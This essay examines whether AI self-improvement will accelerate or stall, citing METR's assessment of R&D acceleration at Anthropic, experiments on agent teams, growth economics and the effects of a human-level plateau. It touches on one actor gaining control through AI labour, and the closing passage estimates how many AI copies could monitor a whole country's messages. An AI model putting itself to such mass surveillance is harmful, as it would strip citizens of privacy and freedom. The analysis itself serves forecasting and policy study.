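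OpenAI's records of its own research suggest that the difference is large. Naam reports that its models succeeded without human help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, and July was no better than the average. On METR's software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, though Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. Still, an AI that could run a laboratory on its own would have to link together many tasks lasting weeks, and these results are far short of that.

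Anthropic's figures show a similar limit. Naam describes a graph from the company in which its models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of research and development tasks but complete none autonomously. He calls the tools incredible, but thinks they still need skilled people to choose the direction and correct them when they go off course.

AI agents can look more useful than they are if people only count their successes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples by taking the low-hanging fruit. If people could have picked those apples easily, the robot has saved them only a little time, even if it picked many.

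This kind of stall might not stop the self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become far better than people at making software efficient while staying near human level at running a company or choosing a treatment for a patient. Progress in the narrow capabilities might later improve the broad ones.

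Some researchers argue that a shortage of data need not become a bottleneck, because most progress in algorithms has let models learn more from the same data. More capable AI also attracts more users and takes on more work, which produces new data. The stall would be permanent only if AI could not learn good judgement even from the results of its own decisions.

### Why estimates of the loop disagree

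Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's current strength using Epoch AI's capability index. In their model, the loop sustains itself if each point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

Those percentages compound. The best score on the index rose by 9.4 points between November 2025 and June 2026. At 9% a point, research would have become 2.2 times as productive over that period, short of the 3.7 times needed to meet the threshold.

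Dividing 9 by 15 gives a strength of about 0.6. Naam is much more sceptical, and calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength in the same way, its current strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. He doesn't expect a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

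Part of the disagreement is over how much AI helps now. Engineers who report large gains are describing work they do with AI. Naam gives more weight to how often AI succeeds without them, and that rate looks modest in OpenAI's records. The reported gains and the modest success rate could both be accurate, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still save a lot of time. Engineers may also overestimate the time they save.

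Eth and Davidson's case for an r above 1 is about a later stage, when AI does all the research. With an r of 1.2, the loop strength today would be 0.6 (1.2 × 0.5) if a 1% improvement in software adds only 0.5% to research effort because people and chips still provide much of that effort. As AI takes over more of the work, the 0.5 should rise towards 1 and the loop strength towards 1.2. The loop strength would stay below 1.2 if experiments or human judgement remained scarce.

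Whether self-improvement stalls therefore depends critically on how the strength changes as AI takes over the work. Cunningham and colleagues say the 9% has been rising lately, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, Cunningham and Whitfill, wrote a note for METR (2026) on why an acceleration might not last. They list possible causes, including shortages of data, experiments and computing power, and AI that is good only at research or only at certain algorithms, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

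### METR's report on Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the self-improvement loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data, including unreleased models' scores.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds the alternative analyses.

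| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

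Faster progress alone is not evidence that AI caused it. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration when developers began training models to reason step by step. On three of the four measures, progress was roughly two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for other models. Developers were making several changes at the time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, and none of them required AI to do research.

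METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls the number very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading of the 80%, progress without the extra help from AI would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast.

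Going from 1.2 to 2 is an increase by a factor of 1.67, which would take a steady loop with a strength of about 0.4. A strength of 0.2 could produce a factor of at most 1.25. So if METR is right, the loop at Anthropic is probably stronger than Naam's calculation implies. But a twofold acceleration is not enough to show that the loop sustains itself, because its strength could still be well below 1, and a one-off jump in productivity could also speed up progress for a while and then fade.

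Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which those who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, software progress would not be 12 times as fast. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, having 12 times as many researchers share the same computers makes it only about 2.1 times as fast.

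METR's researchers disagree about how to read such data. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argued from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR rejected his conclusion.

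Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. In its public risk report in August 2026, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. In September, the company still reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

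The two sides' numbers differ less than their wording suggests. METR used the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and its own later estimate from the benchmark index is 1.9. Both are below 2, but the data are too imprecise to distinguish either from 2. METR nevertheless judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's November estimate also covers newer models, including one that finished training in September or October.

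METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The finding also covers only one company and one year, and Anthropic's staff said AI mostly assisted them rather than working alone. Some bottlenecks might appear only when AI does nearly all the research.

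The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned it could be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. A shortage of checkable answers would look like this in its early stages, with scores rising quickly on well-specified tasks and more slowly on messy ones.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR has disagreed with Anthropic before. In May it reviewed the company's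 February risk report and found the report's case on automated research inadequately supported, partly because the staff survey was weak evidence.

### Chips as slower loops

In the stalls described so far, the supply of chips is roughly fixed. If software stopped improving but computing power kept doubling every seven months, total computing power would grow tenfold in 23 months. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so progress by that measure would continue at about half its recent pace.

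In Greenblatt's conversion, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes each AI system about 1.2 standard deviations more capable. Two years of extra chips could therefore take a system from the level of the best human to clearly above it without any new software ideas. The chips would also allow more and larger experiments, which might restart software progress.

Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens within individual companies, even though AI has had little effect so far on the growth of the whole economy. Under some simplifying assumptions, the strengths of the different loops can be added together. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the loop through training compute and data adds 0.2, and the loop through computing power for research adds 0.3. None of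 them could sustain itself alone, but together they come to 1.1, which is enough. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the economic loops well.

AI could also help design better chips and the machines that make them. But chip factories take so long to adapt or build that a stall in software might last for years before new hardware ended it.

The slower loops could also stall. The doubling every seven months has depended on rapidly rising investment, and shortages of power or capital could stop investment from rising. Chip research has diminishing returns too, as the eighteen-fold fall in its productivity shows. And a stall in software could help to cause a stall in hardware, because investors might then expect less from AI and spend less on chips.

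### What a lasting stall would require

For AI to stay near human level for decades, several conditions would have to hold together:

1. The software loop stays well below a strength of 1 even after AI has taken over most of the research.
2. AI researchers find no substitute for whatever is scarce, such as cheaper experiments or better ways to check answers.
3. The shortage begins near human level, not far above it.
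4. The supply of chips stops growing, or additional chips stop making AI more capable.

The evidence on condition 1 is mixed, since estimates of the present strength are below 1 but at least some are rising. METR's findings count against condition 2 for the next year but are little evidence either way about later years. Condition 4 does not hold now, because computing power is still growing quickly.

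Condition 3 needs a reason why the shortage would be tied to human ability. Diminishing returns and scarce chips could slow AI at any level, so if either caused a stall just above the best humans, that would be a coincidence. Dependence on human data and judgement is a better explanation, because it would hold AI back at about the level of the people it learns from. But this dependence would have to apply to AI research itself. As long as researchers can measure whether a new model is better at enough of the things they care about, AI can learn from those measurements as well as from human examples.

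## What a plateau at human level would still change

Suppose AI stalls for good at the level of the best human experts, perhaps because it never stops depending on human data and judgement. A company could still copy its AI systems, run them faster than a brain, keep them working day and night, and share what one copy learned with all the others. The effect would depend on how much a huge amount of extra labour is worth when other things stay scarce.

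### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a mind to be far above human level:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system in many general fields.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

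A plateau at human level rules out quality superintelligence but leaves speed and collective superintelligence possible. Companies and scientific communities are already collective intelligences, but Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence requires a system far more capable than any of them.

Bostrom also expects each form could eventually develop the others, since a fast or large enough research community could work out how to build better minds. A lasting plateau would therefore mean that millions of fast AI researchers looked for a way past the best human level and never found one. That is believable if the limit lies in the problems themselves. If the limit comes from something research could fix, such as poor ways of checking answers, the plateau might last only until the researchers fixed it.

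### How much labour copies could supply

Someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks puts in 1,840 hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so an AI that never stops does the work of nearly five people even at human speed. At 30 times human speed, it gets through a year of thinking in 12 days.

Educating a human expert takes more than twenty years, but anyone with enough chips can start another copy of a trained model almost at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Naam, around 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time for 88 hours. If each agent worked at human speed, that would equal about 480 years of full-time work by one person.

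Copies can also share what they learn. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, argues that copies of one model should collaborate better than people because their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are identical. A developer can train one copy further and apply the change to all the others. A commenter objects that changes from different copies don't combine well, because training a model for one task slightly worsens it at others. A million copies that had each learned a different job could not simply merge into one expert at everything, though they could still take the time to read each other's notes.

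If AI systems can't get any smarter, their owners will use additional chips to run more of them. Greenblatt estimated that one company at full automation would have the equivalent of a million human-speed workers. If computing power kept doubling every seven months, that million would grow in about seven years to 3.6 billion, roughly the number of people with jobs today. This growth needs no improvement in software, but investment in chips would have to keep rising throughout.

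### From extra labour to extra output

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the AI company has 30 copies in place of each researcher, all thinking at 30 times human speed, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Yet their simple economic calculation gave only a 15-fold speed-up.

They compare this with an estimate from *AI 2027*, whose researchers asked people in the field how they would cope with a tenth of their usual computing power. Respondents said progress would be about 40% slower. With some further assumptions, this implies a 21-fold speed-up from the 900-fold increase in labour. They also suggest imagining the reverse, in which an AI company has one-thirtieth of its researchers and each thinks at one-thirtieth of the speed. Anyone who thinks progress would almost stop should expect a large speed-up from the opposite change.

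Extra copies add less than extra speed. In the simple calculation, doubling the number of parallel workers multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 1,000^0.3, or about 8. If the original workers instead became a thousand times as fast, output would rise 32-fold, because a single fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. In both cases, a fixed supply of chips for experiments limits the gain.

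Some steps also take the same time no matter who does them. Let a be the share of a project's original time that nobody can shorten, and suppose the rest of the work goes x times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (a + (1 − a)/x)

| Share of the work that stays at the old pace | The rest 10 times as fast | The rest 900 times as fast | The rest instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
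| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 90 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 900 | no limit |

If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole job speeds up at most tenfold. A company that had already made the rest 900 times as fast would gain almost nothing from more AI labour, but it could nearly double its overall speed by halving the time the fixed part takes. So its AI workers would spend much of their time trying to get around the slow steps, for instance by building a simulation to replace an experiment, though the figures in the table don't include any speedup from this.

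The formula also gives the time one project takes, not how many can run at once. As News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* points out, a cancer cure needs experiments on living systems that take years to respond, and intelligence can't speed them up. But a thousand AI teams could each run a trial at the same time if there were enough laboratories and patients. People might wait almost as long as before for the first new treatments, then get a great many in a short time.

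### What experiments with teams of agents have found

In October 2026, Naam reviewed the evidence on AI agents that work in parallel and found that more agents can get through many problems sooner but add much less when a problem is too hard for one agent. He concludes that the clearest evidence on larger teams shows gains that are logarithmic or weaker. Logarithmic gains mean that every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If the gains are weaker, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may stop altogether.

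The table compares these patterns with the power laws that economists use. The figures show output relative to a single agent, and the lower three rows start with the same gain from the first ten agents.

| How output rises with the number of agents | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.6 | 4 | 63 | 250,000 |
| Power of 0.3 | 2 | 8 | 500 |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 4 | 10 |
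| No gain after the first ten | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Naam contrasts the experiments with models of self-improvement that assume far larger gains from adding researchers. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 is much closer to Naam's view, though at a billion agents it still gives fifty times as much as the logarithmic curve. Nobody has run a billion agents, however, and Naam's comparison at that scale extends curves from far smaller teams, so like any fitted trend it may not hold beyond its data.

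He also cites OpenAI's internal records, in which the company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of extra agents, because experiments also need chips and agents may have used many of the tokens for other work.

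Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the larger team mostly got the same result sooner. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), teams of agents building software cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Of the four combinations of model and reasoning effort tested, only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort showed a statistically significant difference in score between teams and single agents.

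Groups of agents can even do worse than a single agent. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. According to *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026), most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) argues more generally that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, so humanity's collective achievements don't show what a crowd of AI agents would achieve.

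In another experiment, by NTT Research and Harvard, each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 agents did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. That number probably applies only to this game. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that teams of different models did better than teams of one model, which suggests that being identical has drawbacks for copies as well as advantages.

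There is also some evidence that teams of agents can do what one agent can't. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks with checkable progress, and much of AI research consists of such tasks.

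Noah Smith, who published Naam's review on his blog, wrote in his introduction that he wasn't sure how much the argument mattered while the underlying models kept improving so steadily. That response doesn't work for a plateau, where the models have stopped improving and only speed and numbers are left. Dwarkesh Patel's view, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* sets against Naam's, would still apply, because the kind of progress he describes doesn't require a mind better than the best human's. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, where a lot of progress comes from persistence on problems nobody has worked through.

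### Whether agents could get better at working together

Most of these experiments used models trained to work alone. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents with which they can exchange messages. In Anthropic's four-agent test, the newer model Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Current results may therefore understate what large teams will be able to do, even if individual agents never become smarter.

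In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Trammell builds this possibility into a growth model. Standard models let research go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell thinks this is implausible, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. He therefore adds parallelization technology to the model, meaning whatever lets people or AI agents divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits how fast research can go.

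He describes three outcomes after AI takes over research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard result holds, including any explosion it predicts.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

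The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes one such improvement at the coding company Cursor, which asked two systems of agents to rebuild a database program from its 835-page manual. The old system got stuck because its agents kept making conflicting changes to the code. In the new one, some agents planned, others wrote code, and a neutral agent settled conflicts. It passed every test in all its configurations, and it could record 1,000 changes a second, against about 1,000 an hour for an earlier system. Better organisation made a large team useful where it had not been, though the task had a detailed manual and clear tests, which research lacks.

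Trammell expects a large one-off gain when AI replaces human researchers, because new copies start with the same knowledge and don't need years of training. But their similarity also holds them back. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes testing when extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work by giving teams of different sizes the same research problem and the same amount of time.

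### The dispute over explosive economic growth

Human-level AI would affect the economy most if it could replace workers in nearly every job. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments about whether this would speed up world growth about tenfold. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year, which makes it about a third larger after a decade, while growth of 30% a year would make it nearly 14 times as large over the same period.

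The argument does not require AI to be smarter than people. An economy that doubles its workers, machines and other inputs can double its output by doing everything twice. It also has more researchers, whose ideas everyone can use, so output eventually more than doubles. World economic growth sped up until about the 1960s, while population growth was also rising. It has not kept speeding up since then, and a common explanation is that people in richer countries have fewer children. But an economy can use its output to build AI workers, so a richer economy would have more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the number of AI workers could grow very quickly, and that automating many jobs in a short period would itself raise output substantially.

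They then weigh nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judge most unlikely to be decisive. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but don't think the evidence justifies high confidence.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that bottlenecks can limit growth. Production takes many tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. When machines make some tasks very cheap, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on them, and the tasks that remain slow determine how fast output can grow. Farming became enormously more productive over two centuries, but growth did not explode, because people can only eat so much and their other needs were harder to meet.

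The formula for a project with fixed steps also describes an economy in which tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the labour and machines used for the other tasks stay the same. Suppose AI did half of the economy's work, measured by cost, for almost nothing. Output would double, and further improvements in AI would add nothing more. The gain would be larger if displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, as happened when people left farming.

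Charles Jones has continued this work with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They fit a model to the history of US automation and find that growth accelerates only slowly over the coming decades. Output is a few per cent higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and about a fifth higher by 2060. Their estimate depends on future automation resembling past automation, and AI that could take over most of the remaining tasks within a few years would break with that pattern.

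Both sides can accept the same equations, since growth in the model of Aghion and his co-authors can also speed up without limit once machines do every task. They disagree about whether some essential tasks would stay slow. AI that matched the best humans at everything would by definition have the ability to do them all, so people would keep a task only if they preferred a human, the law required one, or no robot could do the physical part. Even a small remainder would matter. In the formula, if humans keep 10% of the work, the gain is limited to tenfold, though that would still be an enormous change.

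Software is one of the first industries where anyone can check whether more work leads to more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If the bottleneck formula explained the whole difference, nearly two-thirds of the work behind a release would still be done at its old pace. That share could include deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. Programmers may also have used AI for code that was less worth writing. Whatever the cause, AI with the skills of a good programmer would not close the gap between coding and releases unless it could also do the rest of the job, and it still could not supply users for the additional software.

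### How fast factories and robots could multiply

Thinking is often a small part of what a product costs. News India Times uses the Manhattan Project as an example. Of the project's budget of almost $2 billion, 4% went to Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, and 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. If AI had done all the work of Los Alamos for free, the bomb would have been 4% cheaper. That figure understates what the physicists contributed, because there would have been no bomb without them. A cheaper way to enrich uranium would also have reduced spending on the plants, though no idea would have removed the need for them.

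Researchers at Forethought have estimated how quickly AI could expand physical production if it kept building more of what it needed. They call this an industrial explosion and expect it to begin after an intelligence explosion and go more slowly. The early part needs AI only about as good as the best human managers and engineers. AI would tell people how to do manual work, bringing average workers closer to the best. The researchers guess that this could double each worker's output. Better-run organisations would triple output, and people moving from office jobs into manual ones would double it again, making the total increase roughly tenfold.

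After that, growth would depend on robots that can make more robots. The researchers estimate that with today's machines and plenty of AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling worldwide. They base this partly on American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced output worth about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all that output went into more buildings and equipment, the total would double in about two years, and better management could shorten this.

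Production also gets cheaper with experience. Across the economy, costs halve after about three doublings of output, and cheaper robots would multiply faster. Suppose there are 100,000 humanoid robots at first, the first doubling takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings until it reaches six weeks, which is about how fast rats multiply in good conditions. There would be a robot for every person on Earth after about six years, compared with 16 if the doubling time stayed at one year.

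These estimates are uncertain. Factories buy materials, power and parts from elsewhere, so counting only their own equipment leaves out many of the mines and power stations that would have to grow with them. If one essential machine took five years to build, it would slow everything that depended on it. Governments might also refuse to permit so much construction, and people might not want it. But the estimates show that a physical bottleneck could be temporary. A plateau in intelligence would not stop robots from multiplying, and even doubling every three years would mean growth of 26% a year, far faster than any large economy has grown.

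### When a human-level plateau would be transformative

A plateau at human level would transform society if AI could do nearly all human tasks, including physical ones, at a lower cost, and if people allowed it to. Even if no AI were smarter than the best person, output could then grow as fast as chips, robots and power stations multiplied, and most people would lose their jobs. The change would take years or decades instead of months, which is still consistent with Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution.

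The result would be different if AI reached the best human level only where a computer can check the answers. Suppose such tasks made up 30% of the economy's work and AI did them for almost nothing. By the bottleneck formula, output would rise by 43%. Spread over twenty years, this would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, a very large effect for one technology but within what rich countries have experienced. In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz says AI that never got better than it is today would be "Internet big".

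AI that did all office work but had no capable robots would fall between these cases. It might do work that now earns more than half of all wages, which would pass one of Karnofsky's tests. But if physical work and other fixed tasks made up half of the economy, output would only double until robots improved or displaced workers took the remaining jobs. The effect on politics and the people who lost their careers could be much greater than the effect on total output.

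Human-level AI researchers could also have a large effect through a single invention, such as a much cheaper source of energy. This would depend on whether progress in the field comes from many fast attempts or needs one exceptional idea. If Naam is right that extra agents add little on the hardest problems, a million copies of the best living physicist might produce a great deal of good physics without finding a theory to replace relativity. They could still solve the useful problems that nobody has had time for.

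A large advantage in AI labour might not give one country or company control over the rest. Overcoming Bias' *AI In Far And Near View* argues that a society's power depends on dozens of things, including resources, machinery, skills and institutions, so a team that suddenly improves in a few of them is unlikely to overwhelm other teams. This argument is weaker for AI that can do most jobs than for AI that does one kind of work well, because abundant labour would help improve many of the rest of these things too.

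Some uses of human-level AI have hardly any of these bottlenecks. Suppose a government wanted to read its citizens' messages and judge their loyalty, giving each person ten minutes of expert attention a day. One AI working nonstop at 30 times human speed has 720 hours of thinking time a day, enough for 4,320 people. About 23,000 copies could monitor a country of 100 million. Each person's case can be judged separately, so the copies would not have to coordinate, and the government would need no new factories or scientific discoveries. An AI no smarter than a good human analyst could therefore change how a country is governed, with little effect on its economic growth.
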